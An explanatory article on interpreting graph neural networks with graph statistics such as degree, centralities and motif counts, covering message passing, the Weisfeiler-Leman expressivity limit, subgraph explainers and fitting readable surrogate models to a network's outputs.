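# Explaining graph neural networks with node degree, centrality and other graph statistics

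## Graph neural networks and the statistics that describe a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them, usually with data attached to each node. Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a molecule is toxic, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists particle physics, protein structure, traffic and recommendation among other uses, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls GNNs the default kind of model wherever data consist of relations.

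A trained GNN makes its prediction through several rounds of arithmetic that use learned weights and long vectors whose entries have no names. Long before GNNs, network science described graphs with statistics such as how many links a node has, how close it is to the other nodes, and how many triangles the graph contains. One way to explain a GNN is to keep it as the predictor and describe what it does in terms of these statistics. Here, "model" means the neural network and "graph" means the data, since "network" can mean either.

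### What the model does to a graph

A graph $G=(V,E)$ has a set $V$ of $n$ nodes and a set $E$ of $m$ links, which many papers call edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{uv}=1$ if a link joins $u$ and $v$, and $0$ otherwise. Links can have a direction, as citations do, or a weight, but most of what follows needs only undirected, unweighted links. Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$, such as the chemical element of an atom. When the data have no node features, practitioners often give every node the same constant, so the model can use only the links.

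A graph of five nodes is enough to show how the main ideas work. It is a triangle a-b-c with a tail c-d-e:

```
a
| \
|  c --- d --- e
| /
b
```

Almost every GNN works by message passing, a repeated step in which each node updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ of it as two functions:

$$m_v^{(k)}=\text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big),\qquad h_v^{(k)}=\text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},m_v^{(k)}\big).$$

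Here $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of $v$ after round $k$, starting from the features, $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$. AGGREGATE reduces the neighbours' vectors to a single one. Its result must not depend on the order in which a file happens to list the neighbours, so designers mostly use a sum, a mean or a maximum. COMBINE merges that result with the node's own vector, usually through learned weights and a simple nonlinear function. Both functions are the same at every node, which is why one trained model can run on graphs of any size. A popular design, the graph convolutional network, folds the two into one line:

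$$h_v^{(k)}=\text{ReLU}\big(W\cdot\text{MEAN}\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}\}\big).$$

It averages the vectors of a node and its neighbours, multiplies the average by a learned matrix $W$, and sets negative entries to zero.

Each round widens a node's view by one link, so after $k$ rounds its vector depends on the nodes within $k$ links and on nothing farther away. With the learned weights stripped out, one can follow this by hand. Give every node in the example the number 1, let AGGREGATE be the sum, and let COMBINE discard the node's old value. After one round the nodes a to e hold 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the number of neighbours each has. After two rounds they hold 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2, the sum of their neighbours' first-round numbers. The first round gives a, b and d the same value. The second separates d from the other two, because a has neighbours with 2 and 3 links while d has neighbours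 with 3 and 1. (A mean in place of the sum would have left all five nodes at 1 forever; which statistics a given design can compute at all is a large question of its own.)

For a prediction about the whole graph, the model needs one vector instead of $n$. A pooling step supplies it:

$$h_G=\text{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{(K)}:v\in V\}\big),$$

where $K$ is the last round. A plain sum will do. In the hand calculation, summing over the nodes gives 5 before any message passing, which is the number of nodes, and 10 after one round, which is twice the number of links.

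Bahi sorts the field's problems by what the model predicts. In node classification, some nodes have labels and the model predicts the rest, for instance the subject of a paper from its citations. In graph classification, the model learns from a collection of labelled graphs and predicts the label of a new one, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. In link prediction, the model estimates how likely two given nodes are to be linked. A common score is $\sigma(h_u^\top h_v)$, the dot product of the two nodes' final vectors mapped to the range from 0 to 1. An explanation therefore has to account for a node's class, a graph's class or a pair's score, and the useful statistics depend on which of these is being explained.

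### Statistics of a node

A graph statistic is a number that a fixed, published formula gives for a node or for a whole graph, with no training involved. Estrada (2013), in *Graph and Network Theory*, collects the standard ones. The simplest is the degree, the number of links a node has:

$$k_v=\sum_u A_{vu}.$$

The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked. If $T_v$ is the number of triangles through $v$, then

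$$C_v=\frac{2T_v}{k_v(k_v-1)}.$$

Node c has three neighbours, which form three pairs. Only one of these pairs, a and b, is linked, so the clustering coefficient of c is 1/3. Node e has one neighbour and therefore no pairs, so its coefficient is 0 by convention.

A centrality is any statistic that scores how important a node's position is. Two of the classic ones use shortest paths. Closeness divides the number of other nodes by the sum of the distances to them,

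$$\text{closeness}(v)=\frac{n-1}{\sum_u d(v,u)},$$

where $d(v,u)$ counts the links on a shortest path. The formula breaks down when some node is unreachable and its distance infinite. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) recommends harmonic centrality for that reason: it adds up the reciprocals $1/d(v,u)$, so that an unreachable node simply contributes nothing. Betweenness measures how far a node serves as a go-between:

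$$B(v)=\sum_{i<j;\ i,j\neq v}\frac{\rho(i,v,j)}{\rho(i,j)},$$

where $\rho(i,j)$ is the number of shortest paths between $i$ and $j$, and $\rho(i,v,j)$ the number of those that pass through $v$. In the example c lies on the only shortest path for the pairs a-d, a-e, b-d and b-e, which makes 4. Node d does so for a-e, b-e and c-e, which makes 3. Some authors count each pair twice or divide by the number of pairs, so a raw betweenness value means little without its convention.

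The remaining centralities score a node by its neighbours' scores, or by the walks that lead out from it. Eigenvector centrality makes a node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores,

$$x_v=\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\sum_u A_{vu}x_u,$$

with $\lambda_1$ the largest eigenvalue of $A$. Katz centrality counts all walks that start at the node, including those that double back, and discounts long ones:

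$$K_v=\sum_{k\ge1}\eta^{-k}\sum_u (A^k)_{vu}.$$

The entry $(A^k)_{vu}$ is the number of walks of length $k$ from $v$ to $u$, and $\eta$ has to exceed $\lambda_1$ or the sum diverges. PageRank, which Google built to rank web pages, imagines a surfer who follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps to a random node. For an undirected graph in which every node has a link, the surfer's long-run share of time at $v$ satisfies

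$$\pi_v=\frac{1-\alpha}{n}+\alpha\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\frac{\pi_u}{k_u}.$$

On the web, where links have a direction, the sum runs over the pages that link to $v$, and $k_u$ counts outgoing links only.

| Statistic | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Clustering coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
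| Eigenvector (scaled so that c = 1) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Katz ($\eta=4$) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| PageRank ($\alpha=0.85$) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Nodes a, b and d have the same degree but different positions in the graph. Removing d disconnects e, while removing a or b leaves the rest of the graph connected. Node d ranks above a and b by closeness, betweenness and PageRank, but below them by eigenvector and Katz centrality, because the triangle allows many short walks and both of these measures increase with the number of walks. To explain a model by saying that it favours central nodes, one therefore has to name the centrality.

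Node c ranks highest on every centrality here, but that is a coincidence in a small graph. In 1990 David Krackhardt, a social network researcher, published a ten-node graph in which one node has the highest degree, another has the highest betweenness, and two others tie for the highest closeness.

### Statistics of a whole graph

Density is the share of possible links that exist, $2m/(n(n-1))$. The example has 5 links out of a possible 10, so its density is 0.5. Its average path length, the mean distance over all pairs of nodes, is 1.7. A node's eccentricity is its distance to the farthest node. The largest eccentricity in the graph is the diameter, which is 3 in the example.

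Averaging a node statistic over all nodes also gives a statistic for the whole graph. In the example, the mean degree is 2 and the mean clustering coefficient is 0.47. Transitivity, another measure of clustering in a whole graph, is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of two-link paths. In the example it is 0.5, which is close to the mean clustering coefficient, but the two may not be close in other graphs.

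A few statistics come from eigenvalues. The spectral radius is $\lambda_1$, which is 2.21 in the example. Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $D-A$, where $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. It is 0.52 in the example, and is zero exactly when the graph is in separate pieces. *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2024) lists twenty graph-level statistics of these kinds, some known mainly to specialists.

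Motif counts record how often a small connected pattern occurs. The example contains one triangle and three open chains of three nodes: a-c-d, b-c-d and c-d-e. (The nodes a, c and b do not form an open chain, because a link closes it.) The same count works for single nodes: c and d belong to all three chains, and each of the others to one. In the stricter sense that Ron Milo and colleagues gave the word in 2002, a pattern is a motif only if it occurs more often than chance would produce. They measured the excess with a Z-score,

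$$Z_i=\frac{N_i^{\text{real}}-\langle N_i^{\text{random}}\rangle}{\sigma_i^{\text{random}}},$$

which compares the count of pattern $i$ in the real graph with its mean and standard deviation in randomised ones. The choice of random graph matters. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, compare with rewired copies in which every node keeps its degree, so that a pattern does not qualify merely because the graph has a few very busy nodes.

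### Highlighted subgraphs

The usual explanation of a GNN's prediction contains no statistic. It is a picture of the graph with a few links highlighted. This style goes back to GNNExplainer, a method from 2019. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, take a trained model and one of its predictions $Y$, and search for the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction:

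$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant once training is over, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty in the output when the model receives only that subgraph. Trying every subgraph would take too long, so the method assigns each link a number between 0 and 1, tunes these numbers by gradient descent to preserve the prediction while keeping their total small, and then drops the links with low values. A similar mask selects node features.

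One of their tests used 2,000 discussion threads from Reddit, some from question-and-answer forums and some from ordinary discussion, with users as nodes and replies as links. In the question-and-answer threads, the method highlighted two or three high-degree nodes, each linked to many low-degree nodes. That description is an explanation in graph statistics, but people, not the algorithm, produced it by looking at pictures, and different people can read the same picture differently. Suppose the method highlights the triangle a-b-c as the reason for a prediction about node c. The model could be responding to triangles, to a clustering coefficient above zero, or just to a node with at least two neighbours. The picture fits all three, and they lead to different expectations about the next graph.

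Pictures can keep details that graph statistics discard, such as which atoms are in a molecule. Ying and colleagues recovered the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂, which are known to cause mutations, but degree and centrality cannot identify a nitrogen atom. Statistical explanations are suitable when the signal is in the graph's shape or when the reader wants a general claim about the model. In *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a 2026 conference tutorial, Khan, Ke and colleagues criticize much of the work since 2019 for offering one-off explanations of final outputs and giving users numerical scores instead of structures they know from their own field.

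### A model, its statistics and a readable function

Most explanations in graph statistics share one form. Let $f(G)$ be the model's output on a graph, let $s(G)=(s_1(G),\dots,s_p(G))$ be a vector of chosen statistics, and let $g$ be a function that a person can read, such as a short formula, a small decision tree or a few rules. The explanation is $g$, and the hope is that

$$g(s(G))\approx f(G)$$

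over the graphs that matter. For predictions about nodes, the statistics of a node take the place of $s(G)$. The target is the model's output and not the correct answer, so a good $g$ reproduces the model's mistakes too.

The approximation can fail because $g$ is too simple, or because $s$ leaves out something the model uses. The second failure is beyond repair by any choice of $g$. Take as $f$ the two-round sum from the hand calculation, with outputs 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2, and let $s$ contain only the degree. Any $g$ must then give a, b and d the same number, while the model gives them 5, 5 and 4. Add the clustering coefficient and the formula

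$$g=2\times\text{degree}+\text{clustering coefficient}$$

yields 5, 5, 6.33, 4 and 2. It is exact on four nodes and off by a third on the other.

### Faithfulness, legibility and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. That formula is not faithful, because the model adds up the degrees of a node's neighbours and never computes a clustering coefficient. On a star graph with one hub and four leaves, the model outputs 4 for every node, while the formula gives 8 for the hub and 2 for each leaf. The formula closely matched the model on the first graph because of the particular way its five nodes are connected.

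*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a highlighted subgraph by how the prediction responds to changes in the graph. A subgraph is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing the subgraph does. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so a subgraph that completely fails on either one scores zero. The paper proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph that distinguishes a class scores zero. Explanations based on graph statistics need their own tests, because changing one statistic of a graph usually changes several others.

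Legibility is how easily the intended reader can understand an explanation and use it to predict the model's output. Anyone who can count links can apply the rule "add up the neighbours' degrees" to a new graph. A weighted sum of Katz centrality, algebraic connectivity and fifteen other statistics might match some models more closely, but few readers could use it without a computer, and a chemist might not know half the terms. Khan and colleagues draw on psychology and research on human-computer interaction to recommend short explanations built from patterns, rules and contrasting examples, but they acknowledge that what makes an explanation acceptable to users is still an open question.

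Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people believe is the right reason, whether or not the model uses that reason. In the Reddit example, Ying and colleagues remark that the star shape makes sense because a few experts tend to answer most of the questions in such threads. Their observation about Reddit is sound, but it would be equally sound if the model had been telling the threads apart by their number of users.

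Researchers often measure plausibility with artificial data. They plant a known pattern in each graph that determines its label, then score an explanation by how well it recovers the pattern. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues report scores of 0.99 and 1.00 on two such datasets, where 1 is perfect. A high score is good evidence about the model only if the model used the planted pattern. If it solved the task by a shortcut, a faithful explanation would describe the shortcut and score lower.

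### Where statistics can enter

The most direct way to explain a graph neural network with graph statistics is to use the model's outputs. One computes statistics for many graphs or nodes, runs the model on the same graphs or nodes, and fits a simple function that predicts the model's outputs from the statistics. This function is called a surrogate, and its agreement is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model. The method requires no access to the model's internals.

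Researchers with access to a GNN's internal vectors can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a graph statistic from those vectors. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues trained probes on a GNN for a classification task that a model could solve by counting four-node cycles, and the number of such cycles was the statistic the probes recovered best. It is also reasonable to look for centralities inside a GNN, since researchers train GNNs to approximate centrality rankings that are slow to compute exactly, as in *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* (2026).

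Statistics can also serve as the conditions of if-then rules. *ARM-Explainer* (2025) mines such rules for a GNN that searches for the largest clique, a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. *ARM-Explainer* uses ten node statistics, including degree, triangle count, eccentricity, betweenness and the spread of the neighbours' degrees.

Another option is to build the model out of readable parts from the start. *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024) presents a model that learns one curve for each node feature and one for the distance between nodes, and plots of those curves describe the trained model completely. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues replace distance with motif counts and obtain contributions that add up exactly to the model's score. These explanations match the models exactly, but ordinary GNNs were still more accurate on most of the real-world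 benchmarks that Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues used.

Finally, one can compare graph statistics with the importance scores that methods such as GNNExplainer produce, by ranking the nodes by importance and then by degree or PageRank. If the two rankings match closely, the model may depend on well-connected nodes, or the scoring method may favour such nodes whatever the model does.

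## Which statistics a graph neural network can compute

Any of these methods can pick out a statistic that the model cannot compute. For example, the formula for the two-round sum included the clustering coefficient, which a model cannot compute by summing over neighbours, however many times it does so, when every node starts from the same number. An explanation that uses such a statistic may still predict the model's output well, but only because the statistic correlates with something the model does compute. So it helps to know which statistics a model can compute before fitting an explanation.

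### Degree and the counting of walks

In the hand calculation on the example graph, each round multiplied the list of node values by the adjacency matrix. Starting from ones, $L$ such rounds give

$$h^{(L)}=A^L\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The entry for node $v$ is the number of walks of length $L$ that start at $v$, because a walk of length $L$ consists of a step to a neighbour followed by a walk of length $L-1$ from there. Walks of length 1 are just links, so the first round gives the degree.

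After two rounds, node a's value was 5, the number of two-step walks starting at a: a-b-a, a-b-c, a-c-a, a-c-b and a-c-d. Node d's value was only 4 because its neighbour e connects only to d.

Dehmamy, Barabási and Yu (2019) prove in *Understanding the Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks in Learning Graph Topology* that a model with fewer than $p$ rounds cannot, in general, count walks of length $p$. A plain stack of rounds also has trouble with sums that mix short and long walks, because it passes on only the last round's output. Feeding the output of every round into the final layer fixes this, and the number of neurons needed then depends on the length of the walks, not the size of the graph.

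A mixture of walk lengths is what Katz centrality requires. Its first $L$ terms are

$$K_v\approx\sum_{k=1}^{L}\eta^{-k}h_v^{(k)},$$

a weighted sum of the outputs of the rounds. With $\eta=4$, four rounds on the example graph give 1.08 for a and 1.46 for c, against full values of 1.20 and 1.61. Every node has about nine tenths of its score by then. The approximation is slower when $\eta$ is close to $\lambda_1$, because long walks then keep more of their weight.

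A model can approximate eigenvector centrality from the last round alone, if it runs enough rounds. *About the Discriminant Power of the Subgraph Centrality and Other Centrality Measures* (2013) cites the result that, as walks get longer, the share of all walks that start at a node tends towards the node's eigenvector centrality. After four rounds, the nodes in the example have 25, 25, 30, 18 and 8 walks. Scaled so that c is 1, these become 0.83, 0.83, 1, 0.60 and 0.27, and the exact values are 0.82, 0.82, 1, 0.57 and 0.26. On some graphs, such as a star with four leaves, the shares never converge. The hub and each leaf have 4 and 1 walks after one round, 4 and 4 after two, and 16 and 4 after three, and the ratio keeps alternating between 4 and 1. The true ratio is 2, which a model can recover by averaging suitably scaled rounds.

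### What averaging does to degree

A graph neural network's ability to compute these statistics depends on summing the features of each node's neighbors. If it takes their mean or maximum instead, nodes that all start with the same features remain identical, so the network cannot compute even the degree. Dehmamy and colleagues trained one-layer models to output node degrees on graphs of 20 nodes. The model that summed learned the task perfectly from as few as 50 graphs, while the one that averaged failed regardless of how many graphs it was trained on.

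The graph convolutional network in its original form does something in between. It divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of both nodes' degrees, which amounts to replacing $A$ with $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. Starting from ones, and leaving out the links from nodes to themselves that the original design adds, one round gives

$$h_v^{(1)}=\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_v k_u}}.$$

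In the example this is 0.91 for a and 1.12 for d, although both have degree 2. The value depends on how a node's degree compares with its neighbours' degrees. If all nodes have the same degree, every value is 1, whether that degree is 2 or 200. After many such rounds without learned weights, the values on the example graph approach 0.99, 0.99, 1.21, 0.99 and 0.70, which are proportional to the square root of the degree. Such a model can therefore rank the nodes of one graph by degree yet be unable to tell a sparse regular graph from a dense one.

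The choice between sums and means affects accuracy on real data. Xu and colleagues classified the 2,000 Reddit threads later used to test GNNExplainer, giving every node an identical feature. Their model with sums reached 92.4% accuracy, while the version with means got 50.0%, no better than guessing between the two kinds of thread. Adding each node's degree as an input raised the mean version to 71.2%. In principle, multiplying the mean by the degree recovers the sum, so the remaining 21-point gap probably has to do with what the model learned in training rather than what it could represent.

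Averaging loses less information when node features are varied. Xu and colleagues show that the mean is as powerful as the sum when features rarely repeat, and suggest this is one reason averaging models are good at classifying scientific papers by subject. The aggregation step is the first thing to check when explaining a model in terms of degree.

### The 1-WL limit

Even a network that uses the sum is limited in what it can compute. The 1-WL test, named after Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, colours the nodes of a graph in rounds, starting with the same colour for every node. In each round, two nodes keep a common colour only if they already had one and their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. The test stops when a round separates no more nodes. On the example graph, the first round separates the nodes by degree into {a, b, d}, {c} and {e}, the second splits d from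 a and b, and nothing changes after that.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test is message passing without the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues prove that if the test cannot distinguish two graphs, no message-passing model can, regardless of its weights or number of rounds. They also prove a converse, that a model can distinguish every pair of graphs the test distinguishes if its steps never give the same result for two different neighbourhoods. They designed such a model, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the features of each node's neighbours.

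A graph neural network that passes messages between neighbours cannot always tell whether a graph contains triangles. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this with two six-node graphs, $K_{3,3}$ and the triangular prism. In $K_{3,3}$, the nodes form two groups of three, and each node is linked to all three nodes of the other group. The prism consists of two triangles with links between matching corners. Every node in both graphs has degree 3, so if all nodes start with the value 1, summing over neighbours gives 3 at every node after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three. Learned weights do not help, because every node still receives three identical messages in each round. The model must therefore give both graphs the same output, even though the prism has two triangles and $K_{3,3}$ has none.

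That pair proves the point only for triangles and clustering coefficients, because the two graphs have the same diameter, closeness and betweenness. A second pair covers those three statistics. One graph is made of the eight corners and twelve edges of a cube. The other is the Wagner graph, a ring of eight nodes in which each node is also linked to the one opposite. Every node again has degree 3, so a message-passing model with constant features cannot tell the graphs apart.

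| Statistic | $K_{3,3}$ | Prism | Cube | Wagner graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of every node | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Triangles | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clustering coefficient of every node | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diameter | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Closeness of every node | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Betweenness of every node | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, prove that message passing also cannot compute the diameter, the radius (the smallest eccentricity), the lengths of the shortest and longest cycles, the total number of cycles, or the presence of a clique of three or more nodes. Most of these limits hold even when the model also receives the angles between links, as some models for molecules do. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, prove that message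 passing cannot count the exact occurrences of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. It can count stars if the count includes those whose outer nodes are linked to each other. For instance, the number of two-link paths through a node depends only on its degree and equals $k_v(k_v-1)/2$. The example graph has six such paths, of which three are open chains and three lie inside the triangle, but the model has no general way to separate the two kinds. It can therefore compute the denominator of transitivity but not the numerator.

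Kayali and Suciu (2022), in *Quasi-stable Coloring for Graph Compression*, show a single graph in which two nodes have the same final colour but different betweenness values, 6 and 5. They also prove that a stronger test, which colours pairs of nodes, always separates nodes of different betweenness. Some models are built to match the stronger tests, but the computing resources they need grow with the number of pairs or triples of nodes, and Bahi notes that this confines them to small graphs.

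This limit does not apply to centralities based on walks. In *Neighborhood Structure Configuration Models*, Stamm, Strohmaier and colleagues (2022) prove that a node's final colour determines its Katz and eigenvector centrality. It also determines the node's PageRank if the starting colours record how many links leave each node. In an undirected graph, the first round supplies that number. To measure how many rounds PageRank needs in practice, they randomly rewired a citation network of 34,546 papers while preserving each node's colour after a given number of rounds, then recomputed the scores. When they preserved one round, some scores were off by as much as a factor of ten. With three rounds, the error almost disappeared. Their proven bound is much looser. For $d$ rounds, the two sets of scores differ by at most $2\alpha^{d+1}$ in total, which is still about 1.0 for three rounds at $\alpha=0.85$.

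### Close guesses at a statistic out of reach

An impossibility proof needs only one pair of graphs that differ in the statistic but that the model cannot tell apart. It doesn't show how common such pairs are, and a model may estimate a statistic quite well without being able to compute it. Chen and colleagues trained several models to output the number of triangles in random graphs. They divided the mean squared error by the variance of the true counts, so that always predicting the average would score 1. When each possible link was present with the same probability, GIN scored 0.12, which means it accounted for about 88% of the variation in triangle counts even though it cannot count triangles. The likely reason is that random graphs with more links also have more triangles, and GIN can count links. On random regular graphs, where all nodes of a graph have the same degree, its error rose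 to 0.47. For stars with three leaves, which GIN can count, the error was below 0.001 on both kinds of graph.

Someone who compared GIN's outputs with triangle counts on the first kind of graph would find a strong match and might wrongly conclude that the model counts triangles.

In most real graphs, few nodes share a colour. Zachary's karate club, a friendship network with 34 members, has 27 colours, and Kayali and Suciu found that the number of colours in large real graphs is typically 70% to 80% of the number of nodes. In a large random graph, every node almost certainly has its own colour. A model with enough rounds and neurons could therefore assign the correct betweenness to nearly every node of one particular graph, as a lookup table could, but it might still be wrong on other graphs.

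### Distinguishing features and supplied statistics

The proofs above assume that nodes look alike at the start. If each node instead has a unique label, the network can detect triangles. In the first round, each node collects its neighbours' labels, and in the second it receives its neighbours' lists. If a label appears in both a node's own list and a neighbour's list, the three nodes form a triangle. However, the vectors must be wide enough to hold the lists, and a model trained with the labels of one graph may not work on a graph with other labels.

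Labels do not remove every obstacle. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019) shows that, for some graphs with $n$ nodes and diameter $\delta$, a model with vectors of width $w$ needs a number of rounds of at least the order of

$$\frac{n}{w\log n}+\delta$$

to compute the diameter. As Chen and colleagues point out, the paper's arguments rely on all nodes having distinct features, so this cost comes on top of the 1-WL limit. A model with a fixed number of rounds and a fixed width cannot compute the diameter of every graph, however well its nodes are labelled. Ordinary features fall somewhere between constants and unique labels. The chemical element separates a nitrogen atom from a carbon atom, but a molecule may contain twenty carbons.

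Designers can also compute a statistic beforehand and give it to the model as input. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) labels each link with the length of the shortest cycle through it and the number of cycles of that length. This distinguishes the prism from $K_{3,3}$, because six of the prism's links lie on triangles and none of the links in $K_{3,3}$ do. Where all links of a graph have the same values, the extra input is constant and the model is again limited to what 1-WL can distinguish. *Degree-Mass Message Passing for Betweenness Ranking in Directed and Undirected Networks* (2026) similarly adds input features for betweenness, built from degrees several links away. Message passing could gather this kind of information by itself, so the benefit of these features is that they make learning easier.

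Which explanations could be true depends partly on which statistics the model receives as inputs. If the inputs include clustering coefficients, the model may use them, and one can test this by altering their values. If the coefficients are not supplied and the node features are constant, one can rule out the claim that the model uses clustering without running a test.

### Training models to output centralities

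The most direct evidence about approximation comes from experiments that use a centrality as the training target. In an early one, *Multitask Learning on Graph Neural Networks*, Avelar, Lemos and colleagues (2018) trained a single model to decide which of two nodes is more central by degree, betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality. They used 16,384 random graphs of 32 to 128 nodes from four families, and all nodes started with the same vector. On new graphs from the same families, the model was right in 89% of comparisons, ranging from 85% for closeness to 96% for degree. Accuracy fell to 80% on two families absent from training, and to 78% on graphs of up to 512 nodes.

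Results on real networks varied widely. The model averaged 83% on one Facebook network and 61% on another, where its closeness comparisons were right 51% of the time, close to chance. On that second network it scored only 69% for degree. The model could compute degree exactly in one round, so this failure is entirely one of learning, and it shows that training does not always find a statistic the model can represent.

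In July 2026, *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* studied transfer more systematically, with separate models for betweenness and closeness. The betweenness model was trained on 1,400 Erdős–Rényi graphs and the closeness model on 3,500. In these graphs, each possible link exists with the same probability, here 0.15. Each graph had 200 nodes, with about 30 links per node. The paper measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

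On new Erdős–Rényi graphs, the models reached a τ of 0.851 for betweenness and 0.894 for closeness, but sorting the nodes by degree did better, with 0.886 and 0.923. In such evenly mixed graphs, high-degree nodes lie on many shortest paths and are close to everything else, so a high τ there is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about shortest paths.

The study then tested the models on two other families of graphs. In Barabási–Albert graphs, each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, which produces hubs. Gaussian random partition graphs consist of communities, here of about 20 nodes each, with dense links within communities and sparse links between them.

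| Ranking method | Erdős–Rényi | Barabási–Albert | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, trained on Erdős–Rényi only | 0.861 | 0.811 | 0.552 |
| Betweenness, trained on all three | 0.878 | 0.920 | 0.861 |
| Degree as a stand-in for betweenness | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Closeness, trained on Erdős–Rényi only | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.285 |

The first model's score fell to 0.552 on the community graphs, where degree itself scores 0.868. This suggests the model had learned something that resembles both betweenness and degree on Erdős–Rényi graphs but differs from them elsewhere. Using 533 graphs of each family, split as before into training and test sets, raised the score on communities to 0.861, about level with degree. The mixed model clearly beats degree only on the graphs with hubs. Which of two designs worked better also depended on the family. Multiplying the scores from the model's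 two internal pathways worked slightly better than adding them on Erdős–Rényi graphs (0.846 against 0.827) and much worse on communities (0.493 against 0.679).

The study reports no mixed training for closeness, so it is unknown whether training on more varied graphs would prevent the drop to 0.285. The paper plausibly explains the drop by noting that two nodes with similar surroundings can have very different average distances to the rest of the graph, depending on where they sit within or between communities. On three real networks, closeness scores ranged from 0.108 to 0.703, with an especially poor result on the western United States power grid, which has long paths and few links. Betweenness did better, scoring 0.603 to 0.782.

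A model with fixed weights can therefore approximate a centrality on one family of graphs and fail on another. The claim that a model "uses closeness" may be accurate on every Erdős–Rényi graph tested but nearly useless on a power grid, so it has to be reported with the kind of graph used to test it.

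## Fitting a readable model to the network's outputs

To build a surrogate from graph statistics, a researcher needs a trained GNN, some graphs to run it on, and software that computes the statistics. The GNN can belong to someone else, since the researcher needs only its outputs.

### The procedure

1. Choose the statistics. They should be familiar to the intended reader, and the model should be able to compute them or receive them as inputs.
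2. Compute them for every graph, or for every node if the model classifies nodes.
3. Run the trained model on the same graphs and record its outputs. Probabilities are better than classes here, because 0.51 and 0.99 give the same class.
4. Fit a simple function that predicts the recorded outputs from the statistics.
5. Measure how well the function predicts the model's outputs on graphs that played no part in the fitting.
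6. Read the function.

How one reads it depends on its form. A linear surrogate for a two-class model often predicts the log-odds of the model's probability $p$,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx w_0+\sum_i w_i s_i,$$

and the weight $w_i$ gives the change in log-odds when statistic $s_i$ rises by one unit and the others stay put. Since a unit of degree and a unit of clustering coefficient are not comparable, one usually rescales every statistic to have standard deviation 1 before comparing weights. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is the mean degree above 2.1?" and gives an answer at the end of each branch. A rule set is a list of such conditions, each with its own conclusion.

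The two-round sum on the five-node example graph shows the procedure in miniature. The model's outputs are 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2, and the degrees are 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The best straight line through these points is

$$g=0.4+2\times\text{degree},$$

which accounts for 87% of the variance in the outputs. On the star with four leaves, this line fails much as the earlier formula did, with 8.4 for the hub and 2.4 for each leaf instead of 4. Only the test on a new graph reveals the problem. For the same reason one should hold out whole graphs instead of single nodes. Nodes of one graph share much of their surroundings, and a surrogate that does well on the held-out half of a graph may still fail on the next graph.

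### Outputs, not labels

Fitting to the true labels in step 4, instead of the GNN's outputs, produces an ordinary classifier, which describes the data and may have little to do with the GNN. Suppose the GNN and a simple rule each classify 85% of graphs correctly in a two-class task. Their predictions could agree on anywhere from 70% of the graphs, if they never misclassify the same one, to 100%, if they misclassify exactly the same ones.

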